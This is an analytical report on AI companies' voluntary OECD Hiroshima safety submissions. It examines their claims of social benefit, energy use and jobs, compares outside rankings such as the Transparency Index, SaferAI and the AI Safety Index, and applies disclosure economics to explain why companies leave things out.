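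| Somanasi, a learning app in Kenya | OpenAI | Tests in ten schools | Not given |
| Farmer.Chat, a farming adviser in India | OpenAI | Work to deploy it in 12 states | An expected rise in farmers' income, with no figure |
| Forecasts of food insecurity in Malawi | Microsoft | A machine learning study with Catholic Relief Services | Not given |

Google writes that Flood Hub, its flood forecasting system, is "helping protect" 460 million people in more than 80 countries. This is probably the number of people who live in areas the system covers. To judge whether it protects them, a reader would need to know how many received a warning in time and moved to safety. The reader would also need to know how often the predicted flood didn't come, because people who leave home for a false alarm may ignore the next warning.

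The AlphaFold figure is stronger because it counts researchers who have accessed the system, 30% of whom are in developing countries. The science also has outside recognition, since two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The benefits to patients and farmers are mostly in the future, and Google says only that the research "could" produce them.

OpenAI describes work by organisations that use its models, such as Kytabu, which makes the Somanasi app. Kytabu hopes to reach all 33,000 primary and secondary schools in Kenya. OpenAI considers the app especially helpful for students with learning disabilities, which makes this one of the few accessibility projects in its answers. OpenAI doesn't report whether students in the ten test schools learned more.

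Another of OpenAI's examples is Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp that Rising Academies built for students in Sierra Leone and Ghana. OpenAI mentions only that Rori helps students build basic skills "by making learning fun", but it could have given a measured result. In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), Henkel and colleagues studied about 1,000 students in Ghana and found clearly larger gains in mathematics among those who used Rori than among those who didn't.

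Microsoft gives a target that readers can check, which was to bring internet access to 250 million people by 2025 through its Airband Initiative. In April 2025, it reported that it had provided coverage to more than 96 million people, or 38% of the target, but it doesn't comment on the gap. Coverage means only that people could connect. The question was also about the benefits of AI, and internet access isn't one of them.

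Weak evidence of results is a wider problem in this field. *Impact Matters!* (2026), a paper on AI projects in the public interest, finds that they often have unclear goals and that evaluations of their actual effects are missing. It proposes an interview-based audit that asks who governs a project, how it is supposed to lead to the intended benefit, what model and data it uses, and what social, environmental and economic effects it has. A company could answer most of these questions about one project in a page.

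### Development goals and the meaning of "alignment"

Each development goal has specific targets. One target under the health goal, for example, is to end the tuberculosis epidemic by 2030. The UN tracks progress by the number of new cases per 100,000 people. A company that supports this goal could name the target and estimate how many cases its product helped to find.

Anthropic answers 7c by referring to a section of its Transparency Hub that it says "highlights how we use Constitutional AI" to align its models better with human values. In this training method, the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles. A model then judges which answers follow the principles best, and those judgments guide further training.

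This is alignment in the technical sense, which concerns how a model behaves, whereas the OECD asked about a company's choice of projects. A model can follow its principles perfectly while customers use it only to write advertisements, and a simple program that finds tuberculosis on X-rays can support the health goal without any such training. Anthropic's method may make its models safer for clinics or schools to use, but that doesn't show that Anthropic prioritizes projects in those settings.

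In question 7c, the OECD mentions "trustworthy and human-centric AI" as well as the development goals. This wording helps explain why Anthropic cites Constitutional AI, which is relevant to trustworthy AI, but the answer doesn't directly address the goals. Anthropic's 2023 list of principles for Constitutional AI drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which overlaps with the goals but has no targets for 2030.

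OpenAI uses "align" in a third sense when it writes that its charter "aligns closely" with the goals. The charter says the company's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". Almost any development goal is compatible with that aim, so the charter can align with the goals in this sense without OpenAI starting any projects.

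Companies also connect these projects with their environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, which they write largely for investors. The OECD found such links in the first submissions and suggested that contact with investors could strengthen them. Microsoft refers readers of 7c to its 2023 report on the development goals for examples, and Google links to its environmental report under 7a. A good sustainability report gives totals for the same measures every year, so readers can see a bad year. In section 7, companies can describe the successful projects from such a report and omit the totals.

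### Three claims about benefit

A reader could come away from section 7 believing any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The most modest claim is that a company runs or supports beneficial projects. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft give reasonable evidence for this by naming projects and partners that outsiders could contact, though the evidence is better for the projects' existence than for their benefits. Anthropic names no project in its section 7 answers.

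A company might also claim that its main products serve social goals. OpenAI comes closest to supporting this claim, because the organisations it describes use GPT-4, the same general-purpose model it sold to everyone else. It calls these examples a "small sample" of the ways people use its technology to improve lives, but it chose the sample itself. To judge the product as a whole, readers would also need to know what share of its use goes to health, education or farming, and what people do with the rest. Google's AlphaFold can't support the same claim for Gemini, its chatbot, because the two are different systems with different users.

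The most ambitious claim is that the benefits outweigh the harms. None of the four companies provides enough information to test it. Testing it would require an estimate of the harms and some idea of what would have happened without the product. It also matters who gains and who loses, since a saving for a company's customers doesn't compensate a worker who loses a job.

### Energy and the environment

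Several companies used question 6d, where they could have reported harms, to write about benefits. Anthropic gives the same two references to its hub for 6d and 7a. OpenAI writes in 6d that its research partnerships will improve understanding of "how AI can be used to benefit humanity", and refers back to that answer in 7a. OpenAI doesn't mention energy, water or emissions in either answer.

Microsoft answers question 6d with its plan for AI and sustainability. Part of the plan covers the company's own environmental footprint, including low-carbon building materials for data centres and an agreement with the energy company Brookfield that aims to add 10.5 gigawatts of renewable power to the grid. Other parts cover AI tools for designing materials and forecasting the weather, which count as product benefits. Microsoft doesn't say how much electricity it uses, so readers can't compare the new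 supply with the company's demand.

Google cites a study of the emissions from its AI chips, from manufacture to disposal, and of how the chips became more efficient from one generation to the next. Like Amazon's measure of data centre efficiency, this doesn't show whether total emissions are rising. According to the environmental report that Google links under benefits in 7a, the company's total greenhouse gas emissions rose by 48% between 2019 and 2023, partly because its data centres used more electricity. Google doesn't include this figure in the submission itself.

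In August 2025, Google published a more detailed estimate for its Gemini apps. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a microwave oven uses in a second. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would need

0.24 Wh × 1,000,000,000 ÷ 24 hours = 10 megawatts

of continuous power, which is small for a data centre. But the estimate leaves out the training of models, and a median text prompt indicates little about long tasks by AI agents or the generation of video.

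Companies plan to use far more power than this. In 2026, OpenAI announced it had joined a project in Pike County, Ohio, with a capacity of about 8 gigawatts, 800 times the figure above. If the site ran at full power all year, it would use about 70 terawatt-hours, between 1% and 2% of current US electricity consumption. OpenAI says the project will pay its own energy and infrastructure costs and use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water. These promises address local complaints about electricity bills and water use, but not where the power will come from or how much carbon dioxide its production will release.

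The *Hamburg Declaration* (2025), a text on AI and development from Germany's development ministry (BMZ), calls on governments and industry to assess AI's environmental footprint across the whole life cycle and to be open about it. Google's chip study follows that approach for hardware. A company that reports its climate projects under 7c could include its total energy use and emissions alongside them, with the previous year's figures.

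### Jobs

OpenAI had relevant research on jobs but didn't use it in question 6d, where the OECD asked about socio-economic risks. Its answer mentions new research under its chief economist, who joined in November 2024, but gives no findings. Section 1 links to a 2023 paper by OpenAI researchers and a colleague at the University of Pennsylvania. They estimated that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have at least half affected. A task counts as affected if a worker could do it much faster with the technology, so these figures don't predict job losses, but including them in 6d would have given readers an idea of how large the change might be.

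Google lists higher productivity as a benefit in 7c but doesn't discuss jobs in 6d. Higher productivity can raise wages or let an employer do the same work with fewer people. Microsoft reports that it has trained about 14 million people in digital and AI skills. It counts them in both 6d, as part of its response to risk, and 7a, as a benefit, but doesn't say how many found or kept a job because of the training.

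The companies wrote more openly about jobs in 2026, though mainly in policy papers and announcements. Anthropic published proposals for how the US government should respond to "AI-driven labor market disruption", including immediate steps. OpenAI expects its Ohio project to support 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 long-term jobs running the site. These figures exclude jobs that customers might cut or create by using the models hosted there, which could be a much larger number in either direction.

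### Useful record or publicity?

The best argument for reporting benefits is that it puts commitments on record. Microsoft's internet target has a number and a date, so anyone can ask the company whether it met the target. Google's commitment of $120 million to AI education and Microsoft's plan to train another 26 million people are harder to follow up, because neither company gives a deadline for them in its submission.

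Reports can also spread ideas. A charity that reads about Farmer.Chat can ask Digital Green, the nonprofit that runs it, how to build something similar. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations use the reports to see how others handle internal governance and risk, but they give no example of an organisation copying a social project.

The argument against section 7 is that it gives companies free publicity on an intergovernmental website. Bogen and colleagues found that some smaller developers mixed substance with promotion to gain visibility, and warned that readers may come to see the reports as a public relations exercise. Large companies promote themselves too. In 7d, OpenAI describes an event during the 2024 UN General Assembly at which its chief executive, Sam Altman, held public conversations with senior UN officials. In 7a, it lists its Economic Blueprints for the United States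 and the European Union, which are policy proposals, and OpenAI has a large financial interest in AI policy.

Some of the education projects also create future customers. Microsoft offers training on its own AI products and on AI in general, and OpenAI's Ohio announcement includes up to $84 million in credits for students to use Codex, its coding tool. The students may well benefit, and a company has more reason to continue a programme that also helps its business. But here too, companies need to report cash and credits separately, and Microsoft gives a single figure of $4.7 billion over a year for "grants, discounted software, and services".

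On balance, the publicity argument fits the 2025 answers better, because in section 7 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe no project that failed or that they stopped. Companies that try to apply AI to medicine, farming and schools in dozens of countries must have had some failures, and organisations planning similar work would learn a lot from them. The OECD could get some of this information by asking each company to describe one project that fell short of its aims and explain why.

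## How outside studies have measured the gaps

A company's answers in a voluntary safety report can fail in four ways. They may not address the question, may be too general to test, or may mix what the company does today with what it plans to do. They may also be clear but in a form that readers can't compare with other companies' answers.

Suppose a questionnaire asks whether outside experts test a company's models before release.

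| Fault | Hypothetical answer | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | "Safety research has always been central to our work." | A yes or no |
| Too general to test | "We consult a range of experts where appropriate." | The testers' names and the models they tested |
| Practice mixed with plans | "Our approach includes outside testing of every frontier model." | The date the testing began and the models tested so far |
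| Not comparable | "Outside experts spent 400 hours on our latest model," while a rival reports only that it used 30 testers | The same measure from every company |

One answer can have several faults. For example, "We are expanding our work with leading experts" is vague and partly a plan. A company can fill a gap, name its testers or date its plans on its own, but companies will rarely use the same measure unless whoever writes the questionnaire asks for it.

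### What researchers found in the submissions

In a January 2026 study, Bogen and colleagues combined the first 24 Hiroshima submissions with a survey and interviews. The 110 survey respondents answered 8 to 20 questions each, depending on how well they knew the framework. The team interviewed people who had helped design the framework, civil society groups, and staff at major developers and deployers. They also sought out organisations that knew about the framework but hadn't reported, whereas earlier studies had mostly covered participants' experience.

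The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 pages or fewer. All nine Japanese reports had between 10 and 18 pages. But length is a poor measure of content. According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, the second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which had marked several sections as not applicable.

About a third of the submissions relied heavily on links. Large companies with many public documents tended to link most, while smaller ones wrote out more of their answers. About a third of the submissions also referred readers back to earlier answers in the same report.

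Even full answers were hard to compare. Some submissions covered only company-wide practice while others also included details of particular models, so a customer comparing two suppliers might find a general policy in one report and a test of one product in the other.

The study's most important finding is that organisations described red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would show whether these worked. Most also did not distinguish practices they had already adopted from those they were planning or piloting, so a reader could mistake a pilot project for a company-wide rule.

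Bogen and colleagues partly blame questions worded "does your organization", which a company can answer by confirming that a practice exists. On privacy, for example, companies tended to say they had policies but wrote little about how they obscure personal details in training data or stop a model from revealing what it has learned from users' prompts. The problem was worse in answers about accountability and risk.

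Some of the companies best able to give detail gave less of it. Bogen and colleagues conclude that developers under intense public scrutiny "may paradoxically provide less granular information" and direct readers to documents they control. Small developers gave detailed answers about testing but little detail about governance.

The finding about well-resourced developers is plausible but hard to check, because the study doesn't identify the companies in that group. It treats "enterprise technology companies" as a separate group and describes their submissions as detailed and technical. Google and Microsoft build frontier models and also sell software to businesses, so they could belong to either group. The study's findings name only two reporting organisations as examples, and neither is a frontier developer: TELUS Digital and Data Privacy and AI, a tiny German consultancy.

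The team recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, which produced a convenience sample of the people who were easiest to reach. They probably follow AI governance more closely than most of their colleagues, so the finding that about half of them knew the framework, though not in detail, probably overstates how well known it is. The survey is more useful for learning what troubles readers and reporters than for estimating how many of them share a complaint.

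Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which had submitted reports, give it general, unrestricted funding. Co-author Joshua Meltzer had taken a policy job at Amazon Web Services by the time the study appeared. Bogen and colleagues state that donations did not influence their findings, and they do criticise large developers as a group. But the study does not name the companies behind each finding, so readers cannot judge whether it treated donors and other companies alike.

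The OECD's September 2025 analysis covers nearly the same material but has a different purpose. It describes the practices in 20 submissions under the questionnaire's seven themes and gives no scores. The OECD's catalogue entry lists Karine Perset and Sara Fialho Esposito as the authors, and the OECD calls the results "preliminary insights".

This design shows the range of practice well. In its summary, the OECD reports that larger technology firms tend to focus on risks to society as a whole and have more advanced evaluations. Most organisations tell users when AI is involved, but mainly the larger firms are trying out watermarks and similar tools. However, the OECD uses phrases such as "many organisations" and "a small number", so a customer can't tell whether a particular supplier is among them.

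The analysis also accepts the companies' descriptions without verifying them. In announcing the analysis, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The submissions contain few test results that could confirm an improvement, so they show only that developers report taking such steps.

### Scoring what companies disclose

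Neither study graded the Hiroshima answers. Other researchers do score AI companies, mostly on a wider set of documents.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on what they make public about their flagship models. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point:

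- 34 on the resources that go into a model, such as data, computing power and labour,
- 30 on the model itself, including its risks and safeguards,
- 36 on how people use it and what happens after release.

Two team members independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion and then gave each company a chance to respond.

The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to aim for a very high one.

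The results on safeguards closely match what Bogen and colleagues found in the Hiroshima reports. Eight of the 13 companies list the safeguards they add after a model's initial training, and five explain which risk each safeguard addresses. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI publish evaluations of how well the safeguards work, and no company publishes enough for outsiders to repeat such an evaluation. Far more companies, 12 of the 13, publish tests of what their models can do, but only four test for risks before release and report the results when the model comes out.

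The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made several others stricter. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, which still had one of the highest scores, published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

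Scores also depend on how much work a company puts in. Seven companies prepared their own reports for the index, and the research team collected public information on the other six, including Anthropic. The average score rose by almost 10 points after companies responded to their first scores by clarifying or adding information, and AI21 Labs gained 19. This gives companies with staff to spare for the exchange an advantage over equally open but busier ones.

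Wan and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies were keeping their voluntary commitments to the White House. The evidence was weakest for the promise to protect model weights, about which 11 of the companies had published nothing by the end of 2024. Those 11 may have had strong security without disclosing it, but the public had no way to tell whether they were keeping the promise.

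In the 2025 edition of the index, eight of the 13 companies did describe how they prevent theft of their weights. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure a trend. However, Wan and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the figures to new disclosures that companies made for the index. They also think companies can meet this indicator with little or no loss of security.

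### Scoring promises and practice

A transparency score doesn't measure safety, because a company can be open about weak safeguards. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, instead grades the content of frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

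One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it is willing to accept from each kind of risk. This might be an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. A framework scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion. Firm promises such as "we will" score higher than discretionary ones such as "we may consider".

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational, since aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. A score of 34% therefore doesn't mean that a company controls a third of its risks.

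Stelling and colleagues calculated the total score a company would get if it matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion. This "peer ceiling" was 51%, nearly three times the median score.

| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

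Good written policies on governance exist, but most companies haven't adopted them. For instance, seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Risk analysis, which includes setting a limit on acceptable harm, would still be weak in a framework that combined the best parts of all 12, so companies have few good examples to copy.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they graded whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is. A company that sets its capability thresholds far too high can still score well for having them. The boundary between a "partially addressed" criterion (25%) and a "moderately addressed" one (50%) is also a matter of judgment, so the team published its reasons for all 780 scores to let readers check them. It also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which placed third, write its framework. The paper covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy,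 so its scores don't reflect Anthropic's 2026 changes. SaferAI also maintains a ratings website, which it last updated in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute.

A different set of criteria can produce very different percentages. *AI Safety Policies*, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Microsoft 75% and OpenAI 74% while OpenAI was still working on its first framework. Stelling and colleagues later gave them 18% and 33%. The earlier assessment measured the companies against a list of best practices for AI companies, while SaferAI measured them against mature industries, which explains the gap better than any decline in the policies.

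The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has the widest scope, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave grades from A+ to F, worth 4.3 to 0 points. Each expert graded only some of the areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator.

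| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 |
| Mistral | 0.33 |

The boundaries between letter grades are less sharp than they appear. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 assigned to a C+. The institute lists that score as a C in its summary table but as a C+ in its results section.

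Taking part in Hiroshima reporting is one of the index's ten indicators for information sharing, which is one of six equally weighted areas. If the experts also weighted those ten indicators equally, taking part would account for one-sixtieth of a company's overall score, or less than 2%.

The institute says it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether an average of C means that every expert gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F.

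The index provides better evidence when the experts can compare two versions of a document. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says this suggests that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. Anyone can check the change in wording by reading the old and new policies, but it is impossible to know whether the companies would have kept the original pledges.

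### Where the rankings differ

Five companies appear in all three recent rankings. The table shows their order relative to one another, leaving out everyone else.

| Company | Transparency Index, 2025 | SaferAI paper, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

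The three rankings largely agree on which companies belong at the top and bottom, which is useful evidence, but they are not fully independent. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own experts did the grading. All three teams also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that writes good documents will tend to do well in each ranking.

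Whether Google DeepMind or Meta scores higher depends on the study. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They explain that Meta's framework gives more detail on how its models could cause a catastrophe and how the company will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind's wording leaves it more discretion. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated companies on a broader range of safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind also leads Meta in the AI Safety Index, which counts safety research and outside testing as well as written policy.

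SaferAI gives Meta a one-point lead over Google DeepMind, which is too small to matter. SaferAI weights the four parts of a framework equally, and if it counted risk treatment twice, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.6% to 21%. The gap in AI Lab Watch's scores is much larger because the two studies measure different things.

DeepSeek's position varies even more. It is in the middle group of the Transparency Index, along with OpenAI and Google, but gets an F in the AI Safety Index. As a developer that releases its model weights, DeepSeek discloses a good deal about how its model works, but it has not published a safety framework, and the experts found little evidence that it deals with extreme risks.

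None of these rankings matches what the Hiroshima submissions would suggest, so a company's submission is a poor guide to how much it discloses overall. Anthropic comes first among the five companies in every ranking, yet its 2025 submission was the shortest of any frontier developer's and consisted mostly of pointers to other material. Microsoft submitted the longest report, but its safety framework scored 18%, the median, and it declined to take part in the Transparency Index. IBM topped that index but wasn't among the first 25 organisations to submit a Hiroshima report.

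The studies agree more about what is missing than about which company does best. Bogen and colleagues found few results to support descriptions of testing, and Wan and colleagues found that most companies don't publish how well their safeguards work. Both Stelling and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute's experts criticised thresholds that lack measurable conditions and found little independent oversight. These teams used different methods and mostly different documents, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any single company's rank.

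### The dispute over scoring

Organisations that took part in the first Hiroshima round strongly objected to ranking the reports, telling the OECD that rankings could penalise honesty and deter participation. Some also objected to a scoring system that researchers at the University of Tokyo had proposed after interviewing 11 of the reporting organisations. A related criticism is that scores reward organisations for the quality of their documents rather than for how they act.

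The criticism that these studies grade documents rather than practice is partly right. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, and SaferAI gave it credit for what the framework said. Yet xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues themselves point out. A company with strong private safeguards and a thin framework would have the opposite problem and score too low. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell these two kinds of company apart.

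A study can assess a company's conduct if it uses evidence that the company doesn't control. The AI Safety Index uses the results of standard safety tests on models, along with lawsuits and press reports. Meta earned reasonable marks for its whistleblowing policy, for example, but the index's experts lowered its grade because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a former employee may say about the company. xAI received an F for current harms, partly because people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors.

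Whether a score penalises candour depends on what it awards points for. Suppose one company reports that its filters miss 12% of harmful requests, and a second reports nothing. A transparency index would give the first company a point and the second none. A safety index might mark down the first company for the 12% without penalising the second for its silence, which would give both a reason not to disclose such results.

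The Transparency Index does more to reward candour. On several indicators, a developer now gets the point if it admits that it doesn't have the information and names the company that does. For instance, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used.

In the AI Safety Index, OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing fits with its internal use of new models. It disclosed that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute that publishes the index advised it to assess these risks before such use begins. A company could conclude from this that leaving the question blank is safer. However, the disclosure evidently didn't keep OpenAI from ranking first in risk assessment, the area that includes outside testing.

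The evidence is mixed on whether scoring deters companies from taking part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, a research centre that helps run the index, reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to prepare a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Fear of a low score may explain part of the fall. The companies that declined gave other reasons. One said it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit a business that sells to other businesses, and a third that its staff were too busy.

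On the other hand, scoring has led companies to disclose new information. For the Transparency Index's 2024 edition, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. Every company that the index had also covered in 2023 disclosed something new. The descriptive studies of the Hiroshima reports do not include a comparable count.

The main argument for scoring is that readers can't compare reports without a common standard. The OECD acknowledges that comparability across the first reports is "sometimes limited". But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' policies by topic, such as how often they test their models and who oversees the policy, without grading or ranking them. Readers can see which topics each company covers, but they have to judge for themselves whether "periodic" testing is as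 strong a promise as testing every six months.

Results for each criterion would serve most readers better than a ranking or a general description. A hospital choosing an AI supplier may care a lot about privacy and very little about whether the company publishes its organisation chart, and a total score would not show how the company did on either. Wan et al. and Stelling et al. already publish their scores for each criterion. Nobody has yet done the same for the Hiroshima submissions by marking each answer as missing, vague, planned or complete.

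## Why voluntary reports leave things out

Companies that volunteer for Hiroshima reporting still leave out figures they probably have, such as how often their filters miss harmful requests. Economists have studied such disclosure choices since the early 1980s, mostly by modeling sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. These models show when a seller will reveal everything without being legally required to, and when it will withhold information.

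### When silence looks like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller of boxed apples. Buyers can count the apples after the sale, so the seller can't get away with a lie. But the seller can leave the box unlabelled or write "at least six". If the box held seven, the seller would write "at least seven", because buyers would pay more for it. Buyers therefore conclude that "at least six" means exactly six and that an unlabelled box is empty, so the seller does best to state the true number.

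In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman withholds is very unfavourable.

Suppose five firms have true qualities of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and readers value each silent firm at the average quality of all the silent firms. A firm discloses its quality if that quality, minus any cost of disclosure, is higher than that average.

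| Firms still silent | Their average | Who speaks if disclosure is free | Who speaks if it costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 60 | 80 and 100 | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40 and 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 and 40 | 30 | 40 | Nobody |
| 20 | 20 | Nobody | Not reached |

When disclosure is free, every firm except the one with the lowest quality gains by disclosing its quality. That firm might as well disclose too, since readers can infer its quality from its silence. Under these conditions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying, and a voluntary questionnaire would reveal as much as a compulsory one.

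### Costs, doubts and limited attention

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure. In the example, a cost of 15 keeps the firms worth 20 and 40 from disclosing. The firm worth 40 would be left with 25 if it disclosed, but readers value it at 30 if it doesn't. At a cost of 25 the firm worth 60 also withholds its information, and at 45 no firm discloses. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) also describes Verrecchia's later finding that firms disclose more readily when their information is precise, because withholding it then does them more harm. A reliable safety test that all developers used might therefore encourage disclosure even if publishing the results cost as much as before.

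Managers also withhold information that rivals couldn't use, such as earnings forecasts, and Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why. One of his explanations is that readers may not know whether the managers have the information at all. Suppose another five firms have never measured their quality and can't prove it. Readers value these firms at 60 on average. If the firms at 20 and 40 hide among them, the average of the silent group is

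(5 × 60 + 20 + 40) ÷ 7 ≈ 51.

Both firms do better by hiding than by speaking, although disclosure is free. The firm at 60 still speaks.

Readers' limited time has a similar effect. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can absorb only a few facts, and shows that the salesman may then always report the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the least favourable one reported. The companies chose successful projects for section 7 of the Hiroshima questionnaire, which fits this model well.

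### Claims that nobody can check

If readers can't check what firms say and firms face no penalty for lying, all five can claim a quality of 100. The claim then carries no information, and readers value every firm at 60, as they would if no firm had said anything. Readers also can't check a vague claim. Grossman's example is a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which a patient can't verify because nobody has defined "best".

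Outsiders can't check most answers in a Hiroshima submission. The OECD doesn't verify the substance of the answers, and outsiders can't see a company's filters, release meetings or incident records. They can check some facts, such as whether a company has published a policy or paid a grant to a named university, and companies tend to be more specific about these. Google, for example, counts its papers on responsible AI but doesn't say how many harmful requests get past its safeguards.

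Real companies don't claim perfect filters, however, because lying could hurt them. An employee could expose a false figure, a court could order the company to produce its records, or the OECD could remove the report. A statement such as "we apply appropriate safeguards" is much less risky because it is hard to prove false. A precise figure that readers can't verify does little to build trust and could still cause trouble later, so the company does best with a statement that is true but general. This would explain why every participant in the first round reported layered controls but few gave figures on how well they worked.

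The models that include costs and readers' doubts about what a company knows explain other gaps. OpenAI may not know whether students in its Kenyan test schools learned more, so readers can't tell whether it is hiding a poor result or has no result. Not knowing is a weaker excuse for leaving out the number of safety researchers, which a company can count once it chooses a definition. The tick lists in version 2.0 of the questionnaire reduce the doubt. Companies can also reduce it by writing "not yet implemented", as Ema and colleagues advise in their handbook, because this distinguishes a company that lacks a safeguard from one that won't discuss it.

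Readers must also notice when a company is silent. CAIDP counted only 25 reporting organisations by May 2026. Far more would probably have joined if customers had assumed the worst about every developer that didn't report. Milgrom mentions an outcome in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman makes only uninformative ones. He dismisses it as unnatural because a buyer who received precise information would use it. This outcome seems more natural for a little-known questionnaire, since companies have little reason to write detailed reports for so few readers, and vague reports don't attract more.

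### What companies hope to gain

The best evidence on companies' motives comes from *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), which draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participating organisations in April and May 2025. Seven were Japanese, and the other four were Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. The interviews took 30 to 45 minutes per company. Most interviewees had drafted their company's answers, but they spoke for themselves rather than for their employers, and the researchers kept their comments anonymous.

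The interviewees had five audiences in mind:

- international bodies such as the OECD, to show that the company follows emerging global norms,
- governments and regulators, to win their trust and influence future rules,
- business customers and technical partners, to help them assess a supplier,
- the general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs,
- the company's own staff, to build a common understanding of AI governance.

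The reports are uneven partly because they address different audiences. An engineer at a client company may want test procedures, while a consumer wants a familiar example and a ministry wants to know who is responsible. Companies that sell to other businesses often had suitable documents for clients but little experience of writing for the public. Ema and colleagues proposed that each organisation name its main audience at the start of its report.

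The interviews are anonymous, so readers can't link a motive to OpenAI or Google. The researchers didn't interview eight of the participants, including Anthropic, for reasons such as getting no response to their request. They spoke only to organisations that had chosen to report, so the interviews can't explain why Meta or xAI didn't.

Several companies have publicly described their motives. Preferred Networks, a Japanese developer whose products include AI-based interviews, says in the handbook that reporting through a recognised framework helps it earn the trust of clients who care about risk management. Its sales staff can also use the report to explain the company's governance. According to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency* (2026), NTT said at a Tokyo event in November 2025 that more companies were consulting it and more institutional investors were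 making enquiries. NTT linked the increase to its public presentations of its work, so the report may have played only a small part.

Client trust probably matters more to some reporting companies than to others. Voluntary disclosure theory predicts that companies more sensitive to outsiders' opinions will disclose more, according to *Empirical Assessment of Voluntary Disclosure Theory*, a study that uses ratings of companies' disclosures by people who rely on them. A small developer that has to persuade each new client may gain a lot from a report on the OECD's website, while OpenAI's customers already know the company and can try its models themselves.

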